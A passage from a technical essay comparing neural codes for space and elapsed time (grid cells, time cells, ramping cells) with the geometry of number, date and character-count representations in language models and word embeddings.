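with a safety factor C greater than 1. For example, let the first module cover one metre with an error of 1 cm, so that √J = 100, and let C be 20. The second module has a period of 20 cm and an error of 2 mm. The third has a period of 4 cm and an error of 0.4 mm. Tripling the number of neurons has reduced the error by a factor of 25. Tripling the number of place cells without changing the width of their fields would reduce it by a factor of only 1.7.

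The safety factor is essential. In simulations with C = 20, the actual error matched the prediction from Fisher information. With C = 1, Fisher information predicted an even smaller error, but adding modules didn't improve the estimate. Each added module's period was no longer than the uncertainty left by the previous module, so the decoder couldn't determine which repeat of the finer pattern was correct.

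### The best ratio between scales

In *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015) ask which ratio between successive periods needs the fewest neurons. They assume that the largest period equals the range the animal needs and that each module's ambiguity must be resolved using only the modules with larger periods.

The simplest version of their calculation uses a decoder that looks only at the most active cell in each module. In one dimension, a module with period λ and firing fields of width l needs λ/l cells to cover every phase. To avoid ambiguity, its fields must be no wider than the next period. The cheapest choice is to make them exactly that wide, so a module needs as many cells as the ratio r between its period and the next. With the same ratio throughout, m modules distinguish R = rᵐ positions and need

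mr = r ln R / ln r

cells. This is smallest when r = e, or about 2.72. On a two-dimensional floor, each module needs a number of cells proportional to r² and divides the area by r², so the best value of r² is e and the best ratio is √e ≈ 1.65. The best lattice is triangular, because it packs circular firing fields most densely.

The optimal ratios are smaller for a decoder that combines the activity of all the cells, 2.3 in one dimension and 1.44 in two, because the side peaks of a fine module add to the uncertainty unless the coarser modules suppress them. The table compares the predictions for two dimensions with the measured ratios, as Wei and colleagues analysed them. For the predictions, the spread is the range of ratios that require at most 5% more neurons than the optimum. For the measurements, it is one standard deviation.

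| | Ratio | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, most active cells only | 1.65 | 1.43 to 1.96 |
| Predicted, all activity combined | 1.44 | 1.28 to 1.66 |
| Measured, earlier data (6 ratios) | 1.64 | ± 0.09 |
| Measured, Stensola and colleagues (24 ratios) | 1.42 | ± 0.17 |

The agreement is good, but the test isn't very demanding. Each data set matches a different decoder, and together the two predicted intervals run from 1.28 to 1.96. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2019) reports that individual ratios between neighbouring modules range from 1.2 to 2.0, so nearly any average would have fit the theory. Stensola and colleagues also point out that a ratio of 1.42 is very close to √2, which doubles the area of a lattice cell from one module to the next. A sharper test would compare different numbers of dimensions. If bats have a three-dimensional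 grid code when they fly, its ratio should be smaller than the ratio for crawling on a surface.

The assumption about range also conflicts with the capacity argument of Fiete and colleagues, in which the range is far larger than any period. In support of their view, Wei and colleagues cite recordings on an 18-metre track with periods of at least 10 metres. But the boxes in the module study were at most 2.2 metres wide, too small to show how the code behaves over a rat's natural range.

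### Grids from place cells

Grid patterns can also arise in a network that isn't optimized for capacity. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) trained a one-layer network whose inputs behave like place cells. Its learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together, which makes the network perform a kind of PCA. The outputs formed triangular lattices when the connections couldn't be negative and square lattices when they could.

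This is the two-dimensional version of the eigenvalue calculation behind ringing, so the principal components are again waves. Three waves of equal wavelength at angles of 60 degrees add up to a triangular lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5, while two waves at right angles form a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. The triangular lattice's higher peaks and shallower troughs suit a network that avoids negative values.

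Simple bumps can't explain the grid's period, though. With them, the slowest waves, which stretch across the whole box, have the largest eigenvalues, but a real grid's period hardly depends on box size under ordinary conditions. If each bump has a negative surround, the slow waves largely cancel and an intermediate wavelength has the largest eigenvalue.

### Slow waves and fast waves

Haiku's count curve and the remainder code both move around a set of circles at approximately constant rates, but their periods differ. To compare them, suppose each code represents 105 values using three equal circles, scaled so that every vector has length one. One code uses the first three harmonics of the full range, with periods of 105, 52.5 and 35, and the other uses periods of 3, 5 and 7. Both occupy six dimensions.

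| Steps apart | Similarity, slow harmonics | Similarity, periods 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| 15 | −0.17 | 0.87 |
| 21 | −0.44 | 0.77 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.50 |

The slow harmonics produce one smooth bump with weak rings. With the short periods, the vectors for neighbouring values are almost orthogonal, and the most similar vectors belong to values 15 steps apart. The distance between even these vectors is 0.50, compared with 0.13 between neighbours in the slow code.

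The short periods are therefore better when noise is low. At a noise level of 0.07 per coordinate, the nearest-point decoder picks the wrong value in about one case in 3,000, and the typical error is 0.3 steps, versus 0.5 for the slow harmonics. At a noise level of 0.1, it picks the wrong value in about 1.3% of cases. Most of these errors are 15 steps, so the typical error rises to 1.8 steps, versus 0.8 for the slow harmonics.

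The character-count curve resembles the slow code. Each of Haiku's ten count features is active over one continuous range, whereas features in a code with short periods would have many equal peaks. In the open models, the main helix turns only once in about 155 characters. The rings in Haiku's similarity matrix are much weaker than the central band, and they come from having few harmonics, not from a set of short periods like those of a grid code.

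### Written numbers in language models

Language models use short-period codes for numbers that appear in text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99, each a single token. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 have strong periodic components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also increases roughly linearly with the number.

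They fitted the vectors with a linear term and circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A screw line has this form, but their fit doesn't require the circles to be round or at right angles to each other. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the fitted vector for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The fitted vector raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual vector. The same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A fit to numbers in shuffled order didn't have this effect.

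The fit isn't a complete description of how GPT-J represents numbers. It did worse than principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

Circles make addition convenient, because a fixed rotation adds a fixed number and the circles don't need to exchange carries. Fiete and colleagues see the same advantage for a rat, which can update every grid module separately as it moves. Adding two numbers that both vary is harder, because

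cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

contains products, which a linear map can't compute. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads copy the codes for both numbers to the last token, and nonlinear layers in the middle of the network then construct the code for the sum.

Periods 2, 5 and 10 together distinguish only ten values, because the remainders for 2 and 5 already determine the last digit. The circle of period 100 and the linear term have to supply the tens. The arrangement therefore lacks the large range of a remainder code and is closer to a nested code. Its periods most likely reflect decimal notation. The last-digit features for years that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama fit the same pattern.

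Llama-3.1-8B thus represents written numbers with short periods but character counts with a slow curve, although the two ranges are similar. A likely reason is that the model can read a written number exactly from its token but has to estimate the count from many tokens. If the estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5, as Haiku's probes do, averaging over that error leaves a circle of period 150 with 98% of its radius and one of period 50 with 82%, but shrinks a circle of period 10 to less than 1%. A circle for the last digit of the count, which has period 10, would therefore carry almost no information.

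## Two brain codes for elapsed time: ramping signals and time cells

Haiku's character count restarts at every newline. Brains similarly track the time since an event, and neuroscientists have found two kinds of code for it. A ramping cell's firing rate rises or falls steadily after the event, so the rate indicates how much time has passed. Time cells fire one after another, each at its own delay, much as place cells fire in sequence when an animal runs along a track.

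The two codes trace different curves. If every cell's firing rate changes linearly, the population's activity moves along a straight line, however many cells there are. If the rates all decay exponentially with the same time constant, the path is still straight, but the activity moves along it more and more slowly. But if ten time cells fire in turn for equal periods without overlapping, the activity points in ten perpendicular directions. PCA then gives nine components, each with 11% of the variance.

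### Time cells in the hippocampus

In *Hippocampal "time cells" bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events*, MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues (2011) recorded 333 neurons in four rats during a memory task. A rat sampled an object, waited about 10 seconds, and then smelled an odour. It had to dig for a reward if the odour belonged with the object and hold back if it didn't. During the wait, 175 of the neurons fired, typically at a specific moment. Their combined firing covered the whole delay, and cells that peaked later fired for longer.

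The rats moved around while they waited, so a place cell could look like a time cell if the rat always reached the same spot at the same point in each wait. MacDonald and colleagues therefore compared statistical models of each cell's firing. Adding time to a model that already included location improved it for 75% of the cells, and adding location to a model with time improved it for 80%. Most of these cells therefore encode both time and location.

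Much of the sequence also changes with the length of the delay. When the researchers roughly doubled the delay, 51 of 80 active neurons changed their firing in ways that fit neither fixed timing nor timing stretched in proportion to the delay. Most of the others still fired the same number of seconds after the delay began, and only five stretched their timing proportionally.

### Slow signals outside the hippocampus

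The lateral entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, has a slower code. In *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex*, Tsao, Sugar and colleagues (2018) recorded cells there while rats foraged for more than an hour in a box whose walls changed between black and white. About 20% of 451 cells varied with time but not with wall colour or position, compared with 2% in area CA3 of the hippocampus. The statistical model included time only as a steadily increasing variable, so it could detect ramps in firing but not bumps. A separate search found little sign of time cells.

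The researchers then trained a linear decoder to identify which of 24 periods (12 trials and the 12 gaps between them) a stretch of activity came from. With equal numbers of cells from each area, the decoder was right 46% of the time for the lateral entorhinal cortex and 20% for CA3, compared with 4% for guessing.

Individual ramps are only part of this code. When Tsao and colleagues removed every cell their model had classed as time-selective, the decoder did almost as well as with an equally large random sample (77% against 79%). The population must therefore follow a more complicated path than a straight line. Kanter, Lykken and colleagues (2024) found in *Event structure sculpts neural population dynamics in the lateral entorhinal cortex* that activity in this area drifts in one direction along a one-dimensional manifold. This is compatible with a more complicated path because a one-dimensional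 manifold can still wind through many dimensions.

Unlike a clock, the signal also depends on what the rat is doing. When rats ran a repetitive figure-eight course, the decoder identified the trial with 10.6% accuracy, down from 21.5% in matched foraging data. Its accuracy for time within a trial rose from 18% to 45%, where chance was 17%. Tsao and colleagues conclude that this area reflects the passage of time because the rat's experience keeps changing.

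At shorter timescales, the code is closer to a set of simple decays. Bright (2023), in *A scale-invariant representation of temporal context*, analysed recordings from the entorhinal cortex of two macaques that viewed each image for five seconds, and found 109 temporal context cells. Most responded within a second of the image's appearance and then returned to their baseline firing rate, each at its own speed. A decoder could estimate the time since the image appeared with an average error of 0.93 seconds, a modest improvement on the 1.25 seconds that comes from always answering 2.5 seconds. Most of the information is about the first few seconds.

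*Ramping cells in the rodent medial prefrontal cortex encode time* (Cao, Bright and Howard, 2024) reports the same pattern at both ends of an interval. Gerbils experienced an interval of 3 to 7.5 seconds, then had to reproduce it by running on a treadmill. In 331 "past" cells, activity peaked near the start and decayed exponentially. In 391 "future" cells, it rose exponentially and peaked just before the end. An exponential fitted 647 of these 722 cells better than a bell-shaped curve, and the rates of decay and growth formed a continuous range across cells.

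In many timing tasks, a cell that ramps up before an action may represent an expected reward or a planned movement instead of time, as *Timing as an intrinsic property of neural networks* points out. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics* (2026) provides some evidence against this as a general explanation. Mice in that study passively received repeated sights and sounds, with no timing task, and neurons in their visual and parietal cortex still ramped at different speeds. Whether the mice used this information is unknown.

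### How decays can produce time cells

In 2012, Karthik Shankar and Marc Howard proposed a theory that connects the two codes. It describes two layers of cells, as does *Spatialization of Time in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal System*. Each cell in the first layer is a leaky integrator, which adds up its input and loses activity at a rate proportional to its current activity. If a cell's decay rate is s, its activity t seconds after a brief event is e^(−st).

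Now suppose the input continues over time, and let f(τ) be its strength τ seconds ago. The cell's activity is

F(s) = ∫ f(τ) e^(−sτ) dτ, integrated over τ from 0 to ∞.

This is the Laplace transform of the past. Different histories have different transforms, so the first layer would retain the whole history if there were no noise and its cells covered every possible decay rate. Each cell's activity only has to decay at its own rate, and the cell needs no information about how long ago the event was.

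The second layer recovers the history approximately by taking weighted sums of the first. Three decay rates are enough to show how this works:

| Seconds since event | Rate 2 | Rate 1 | Rate ½ | Rate 1 minus rate 2 | Rate ½ minus rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
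| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The first three columns of activity only fall, but the two differences rise and then fall. The first difference peaks at 0.69 seconds and the second at 1.39. The second bump is the first stretched by a factor of two, because both of its rates are half as large. Halving the rates again would give a cell that peaks at 2.77 seconds and is twice as wide as the second.

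Adding rates makes the bumps sharper. For example, e^(−t) − 2e^(−2t) + e^(−3t) peaks at 1.10 seconds, and its width at half height is 1.8 times its peak time, compared with 2.5 times for the difference of two rates. But the peak is lower and the larger weights amplify noise in the first layer, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a third of its value with two rates.

Shankar and Howard use a standard formula for approximately inverting a Laplace transform. It takes the kth derivative of F with respect to s, which a network can approximate with weighted differences between at least k + 1 neighbouring rates. Apart from a constant factor for each cell, the result after a single event is

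(st)ᵏ e^(−st).

This bump peaks at t = k/s and has a width of about √(k + 1)/s. The ratio of width to peak time is √(k + 1)/k, which is the same for every cell, so the theory predicts that time cells' fields widen in proportion to their peak time.

### Even spacing on a logarithmic axis

If the decay rates also form a geometric series, so do the peak times, for example 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. These times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, where the fields also have equal widths. The density of cells that peak at delay t is proportional to 1/t, so fewer cells peak at long delays.

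Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, tested both predictions on 131 time cells from four rats running on a treadmill during an eight-second delay. They first had to rule out an artefact of averaging trials. If a cell fires a little earlier on some trials and later on others, the average makes its field look wider than it is on any single trial. For 93 of the 131 cells, the firing time varied between trials by more than the width of the field on a single trial. Averaging over many tokens could blur a language model's tuning curves in the same way.

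When a model estimated the two kinds of variation separately, the fields still widened, by about 0.14 seconds per second of delay. The researchers also assumed that the density of peak times is proportional to t^(−α) and estimated α. Its value would be 0 if the peaks were evenly spaced in ordinary time and 1 if they were evenly spaced in logarithmic time. The estimate was 0.92 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.11), which is strong evidence that the peaks are spaced approximately logarithmically. The evidence on widths is weaker, because peak time explains only about a quarter of their variation.

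The widths are also a problem for the simplest version of the Laplace account. A width of 0.14 times the peak time requires k to be about 52, so each time cell would have to combine at least 53 decaying cells, with large weights of alternating sign. Even a little noise in the decays would swamp the result. If time cells do come from temporal context cells, something else probably narrows the time cells' responses, perhaps connections among them.

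When time cells are spaced logarithmically, slowing everything down by a factor a moves the activity a fixed distance along the sequence of cells, because log(at) = log a + log t. Cao and colleagues point to artificial networks with logarithmically spaced time cells that learned spoken digits at normal speed and then recognised much faster or slower speech without retraining.

Decaying cells can have the same property. Suppose there are very many of them, with rates spread evenly from zero upwards. The inner product of their activity at times t and u is then 1/(t + u), which gives a cosine similarity of

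2√(tu)/(t + u).

This depends only on the ratio of the two times. For time cells with the Laplace formula's bumps and rates spread evenly on a logarithmic axis, the cosine similarity is the same expression raised to the power 2k:

| Ratio of the two times | Decaying cells | Time cells, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

After the activity vectors are rescaled to length one, the ramping and time-cell curves are therefore both screw lines in the logarithm of time. Each moment resembles a much narrower range of neighbouring times in the time-cell code than in the ramping code, and similarity doesn't oscillate with separation in either code.

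### Which code is easier to use?

Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2020), in *Neural Sequences as an Optimal Dynamical Regime for the Readout of Time*, argue for sequences. They trained eight mice to expect a reward three seconds after one odour and six seconds after another, and recorded from the premotor cortex and the striatum, a deeper region that receives input from it. A flexible decoder could read the time equally well from both areas, but activity in the striatum was more like a sequence, with each cell active for a smaller part of the delay.

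Zhou and colleagues then simulated five downstream cells that each had to respond at a different moment, with no negative weights allowed. These cells did better with input from the striatum. They repeated the test on 15 artificial codes, including ramps, exponential decays, waves of many frequencies and sequences. The more a code resembled a sequence, the better the readout was (a correlation of 0.89).

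This argument depends largely on restricting the weights to one sign. A sum of falling signals with positive weights can only fall, so it can't produce a bump three seconds after the event. The bumps in the table above require subtraction. The restriction is reasonable for the brain, where the cells projecting from one area to another are usually all excitatory or all inhibitory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ramps and decays can also drive complex patterns if the weights can have both signs, as they can in a transformer.

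Ramping codes need fewer cells than time-cell codes, because one ramping cell can cover a whole delay, and a threshold on its rate can trigger an action at the right moment. They don't necessarily use fewer spikes, though. Suppose 100 cells ramp from 0 to 20 spikes per second over ten seconds, and a decoder observes them for a tenth of a second. Halfway through the delay, the error predicted from Fisher information is about 0.5 seconds. With 100 time cells that have the same peak rate and fields with a standard deviation of one second, the predicted error is 0.14 seconds, and the population fires half as many spikes.

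Another argument for ramps is that they generalise to new durations, since changing the slope changes when the cell reaches its threshold. *A Temporal Signal-Processing Circuit Based on Spiking Neuron and Synaptic Learning* reviews experiments in which ramps became shallower when the delay was longer. But sequences can change speed too. *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* (2024) reports that in rats, the speed of a sequence closely tracked the interval the animal chose on each trial.

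In *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022) trained artificial networks of 200 units to respond after three or six seconds. Some received a continuous input whose level indicated the duration, and others received one of two brief cues. Both groups developed sequences. Intermediate input levels produced intermediate durations in the first group, but mixing the two cues in the second group produced responses close to three or six seconds. This suggests that generalisation depends on how the input specifies the duration rather than on the shape of the code.

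Ramps and decays in the entorhinal cortex can coexist with time cells in the hippocampus, and weighted sums can convert one code into the other. For the three decaying cells in the earlier table, one principal component accounts for 95% of the variance in activity over eight seconds, so the curve is nearly straight. If we keep the fastest cell and replace the other two with the two bumps, scaled to a peak of one, the first component accounts for only 80%, so the curve is less straight. This conversion is reversible, so both versions contain the same information.

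An independent error of 0.05 in each decaying cell becomes an error of 0.28 in each of these bumps. Converting decays into time cells can protect the elapsed time from noise that enters later, but it can't remove noise already in the decays.

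## Ripples that come from the statistics of the training data

Karkada and colleagues explain the curves for months, years and places by the statistics of ordinary text. Their explanation doesn't assume that the curves serve a purpose, such as accuracy under noise or easy readout, although engineers and neuroscientists usually explain a code's shape that way.

### From co-occurrence to vectors

The theory starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The matrix

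Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

measures the departure from that. If "December" and "January" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their entry is 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. The entry is 0 at the chance rate and −2 if the words never occur together. It stays close to the logarithm of the ratio (log 3 is 1.10), but it can't become infinite.

Training word2vec approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose inner products match M with the least total squared error. This is the low-rank approximation that produced ringing earlier, but the target now comes from text. The best vectors again come from the leading eigenvectors.

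Karkada and colleagues then assume translation symmetry, which means that for words on a continuum, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ times a function of the distance between i and j. For example, January and February would co-occur at the same relative rate as July and August. This symmetry makes the part of M that covers the months a circulant matrix, so each month's coordinates are sines and cosines that complete whole numbers of cycles in a year.

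### A line with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so the waves have to fit a line with two ends. Put the years on a scale from −1 to 1 and let the similarity of x and y be e^(−|x − y|/σ), which falls by a factor of e over a distance σ. An eigenvector is now a function φ with

∫ e^(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x), integrated over y from −1 to 1.

Differentiating the left side twice gives the same integral divided by σ², minus 2φ(x)/σ. The second term comes from the sharp peak of the similarity at y = x. Substituting λφ for the integral gives

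φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

The solutions are sin kx and cos kx. Each coordinate has size √λ, so faster waves have smaller coordinates.

The conditions at the ends of the interval determine which frequencies k are possible. At x = 1, every other year lies on the same side, so the slope of the integral there is −1/σ times its value, which gives φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ. For the sines, this means tan k = −σk. PCA subtracts the mean, which does not change the sines because their mean is already zero, but turns the cosines into cos kx − (sin k)/k and changes their condition to tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). With σ = 2, these are the conditions that Diaconis, Goel and Holmes found for horseshoes.

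For σ = 0.5, so that similarity falls by a factor of e over a quarter of the range, the first six components are:

| Component | Wave | Cycles over the range | Size relative to the first | Variance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 0.73 | 1 | 35% |
| 2 | cosine | 1.11 | 0.76 | 55% |
| 3 | sine | 1.62 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 4 | cosine | 2.06 | 0.45 | 72% |
| 5 | sine | 2.58 | 0.36 | 77% |
| 6 | cosine | 3.04 | 0.31 | 80% |

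Plotting any two of these coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The second component plotted against the first forms a horseshoe whose ends curl inwards, with the earliest years at the lower left, the middle years at the top and the latest years at the lower right. When the third component is plotted against the first, the curve starts high on the left, dips, rises to a peak right of the centre and drops again. In three dimensions, the third coordinate makes the horseshoe ripple.

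### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence for 25,000 words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training a network, so this comparison mainly tests whether real text is symmetric enough for the formulas to work, and it is. Co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with separation for both months and years, and the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 and of the 365 calendar dates trace the predicted Lissajous curves.

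Irregularities in the training data's statistics distort these curves, as we would expect if the statistics produce them. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years co-occur unusually often with others. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

About half of M's eigenvalues are negative, which violates an assumption of the simplest version of the theory. The formulas correctly predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the coordinates, but usually not their overall scale.

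The same shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a loop and the years an open curve. The similarity matrix for years also has bright bands a hundred years apart, because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token and 1735, 1835 and 1935 therefore get similar vectors. These bands are not ringing, though they could easily be mistaken for it.

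For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers modelled similarity as falling exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, in a Google text embedding model and in Gemma. For Gemma, the researchers left out the first component, which mostly picked out states with two-token names such as West Virginia.

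They judged most of these matches by eye. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis of months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample and measured how well the predictions matched. A function of only the separation between months explained 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence. The embeddings' first four components had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted components, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

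Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. Chord statistics in Bach's chorales hardly change when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, and the predicted arrangement of 24 chords matched the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The match was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, but they derived that prediction from ChordBERT's own similarity matrix. The ChordBERT test therefore shows that the network's vectors are symmetric, but not that the symmetry came from the data.

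### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on co-occurrence between months. They set every month–month entry of the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as though the months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving out "May"), and their inner products closely matched the deleted co-occurrence pattern.

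Their explanation is that the time of year is a hidden variable that affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often in winter and "beach" more often in summer, so each month still has its own pattern of co-occurrence with such words. Suppose word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump with an average of zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging the product of two such probabilities over the year gives

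Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the difference between the two favourite times. Translation symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

This also explains why the deletion had so little effect. If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, and each entry of M is c times the cosine of the angle between two words' seasons, then the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of cN/2. With 1,000 seasonal words, that is 500c. The 144 deleted month–month entries form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is only 6c, so deleting them barely moves the leading eigenvectors. The months keep roughly the same positions because their entries with words like "ski" and "beach" remain.

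A smaller experiment supports the argument. With all month–month entries still set to zero, the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but using the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words was not. The error in the recovered circle shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the number of seasonal words.

### Why compression matters

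The circle survived the deletions because 1,000 dimensions can hold only the strongest patterns among 25,000 words. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce all of M would also reproduce the deleted entries.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show in a simpler setting that whether the same correlations produce a circle can depend on how much the network has to compress the features. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an input into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it, on 12 features correlated in a cycle like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used a rectifier to remove the negative interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

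In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, interference between features was harmful, and the networks placed correlated features at right angles if they could and side by side if they couldn't. Prieto and colleagues found that interference can also help. A text that mentions "December" is more likely to mention "Christmas", so it helps if the vector for "December" also partly activates "Christmas". They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions to record which of 10,000 words appear in passages of Wikipedia, and the months again formed a circle.

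Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours this kind of solution. Giving each of d features a separate direction of length one requires a total squared weight of about d. Projecting the features onto their m strongest principal components requires only m, and m is much smaller than d when compression is strong.

### Models that predict the next token

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to factorise a co-occurrence matrix. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a related result for next-token prediction. Its example is the prompt "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" Suppose that moving the starting day forward by one also shifts all the answer probabilities forward by one. The analysis covers only the last layer, whose vectors can take any values within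 a limit on their total size. In the best solution, the inner products among the seven prompts' vectors form a circulant matrix, and so do those among the output vectors for the seven days.

The output vectors form a smooth curve only if neighbouring days have similar answers. A circulant matrix isn't enough, because seven vectors that are all equally far apart have one too. Du and colleagues prove that the output vectors take this arrangement when the answers are interchangeable, as favourite colours might be.

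Changing the training data gives better evidence that its statistics shape real transformers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and examined their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall frequencies of numbers, which removed any link between a number and its context, the score fell to chance.

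The embeddings still had strong Fourier components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, because how often each number appears in text varies with the same periods. An LSTM, an older type of network, had an even stronger period-10 component and also scored at chance. A periodic component in a set of vectors is therefore weak evidence that a network has a usable periodic code. However, Fu and colleagues studied the short periods of written numbers, and nobody has reported the same experiment for a slowly varying curve like the one for years.

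### Distance along the curve

If text statistics determine similarity, distances between vectors should say something about distances between the things they represent. Modell and colleagues prove a theorem about this. They assume that, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity is a smooth function g(d²) that falls as d grows. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is then

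2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²,

so the distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem: the length of any path on the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path in the original quantity. For the Gaussian similarity e^(−d²/2σ²), the factor is 1/σ. Bends make no difference, so a heavily rippled curve can still preserve distances, as long as we measure along it and not straight across.

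They tested this by estimating distances along the curves for dates, colours and years. Dates fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance on the curve and distance in the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. Years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 didn't fit at all at first, because recent years were too far apart. The fit became very good (0.99) when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1990 to 1999 is 4.7 times as long as 1900 to 1909. They chose this formula after the first one failed, so the exact logarithm warrants some caution. But the stretching itself conflicts with translation symmetry in calendar years, at least for GPT-2.

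The theorem also doesn't apply to an exactly exponential similarity, because e^(−d/σ) has a sharp peak at d = 0 and so isn't a smooth function of d². Like the Wiener helix, the resulting curve has no definite length, because the measured length keeps growing as the steps get shorter. With σ = 50 years, a century is 6.0 long when measured in ten-year steps but 19.9 in one-year steps. Keeping only a few components removes the sharp peak and gives the curve a definite length. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project vectors into a few dimensions before distances matched, although they suspect that the other dimensions hold further aspects of meaning.

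### Rippled coordinates, no ringing

Exponentially decaying similarities produce ripples without ringing, as in the opening example, where similarity halved at every step. On a circle, subtracting the mean makes the similarity negative for distant values but doesn't add ringing, because the similarity still falls all the way to the opposite side.

These statistics produce ringing only if we discard dimensions. Suppose similarity falls by a factor of e over 5% of a circle's circumference. If we keep only the constant and the first two harmonics, similarity falls to −0.17 a little under a third of the way round and rises to 0.14 on the opposite side. The triangular band, which was meant to represent what a network needs rather than what a text contains, gave −0.22 and 0.17 in the same five dimensions. So we can't tell from ringing alone which of the two produced a curve.

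### A character count is not a word

Character counts are a problem for the statistical account. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku computes the count itself. No token in its training text means "42 characters into the line", so there is no Pᵢⱼ for counts and no matrix M.

We could define something similar for counts, since successive tokens in a line have counts only a few characters apart, and so nearby counts occur close together. Karkada and colleagues suggest that an animal learning to predict its next position from past paths would develop wave-like codes for a similar reason. But Haiku is trained to predict tokens, not counts, so the theorem about word embeddings doesn't apply to counts without a further argument.

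The theory applies more directly to token lengths, because every token has an embedding and co-occurrence statistics. Tokens of similar length might occur in similar contexts, which could help explain why Haiku's embeddings form a curve when averaged by length. Karkada and colleagues didn't test this, and even if it's true, it wouldn't determine the shape of the curve that represents the count later layers compute.

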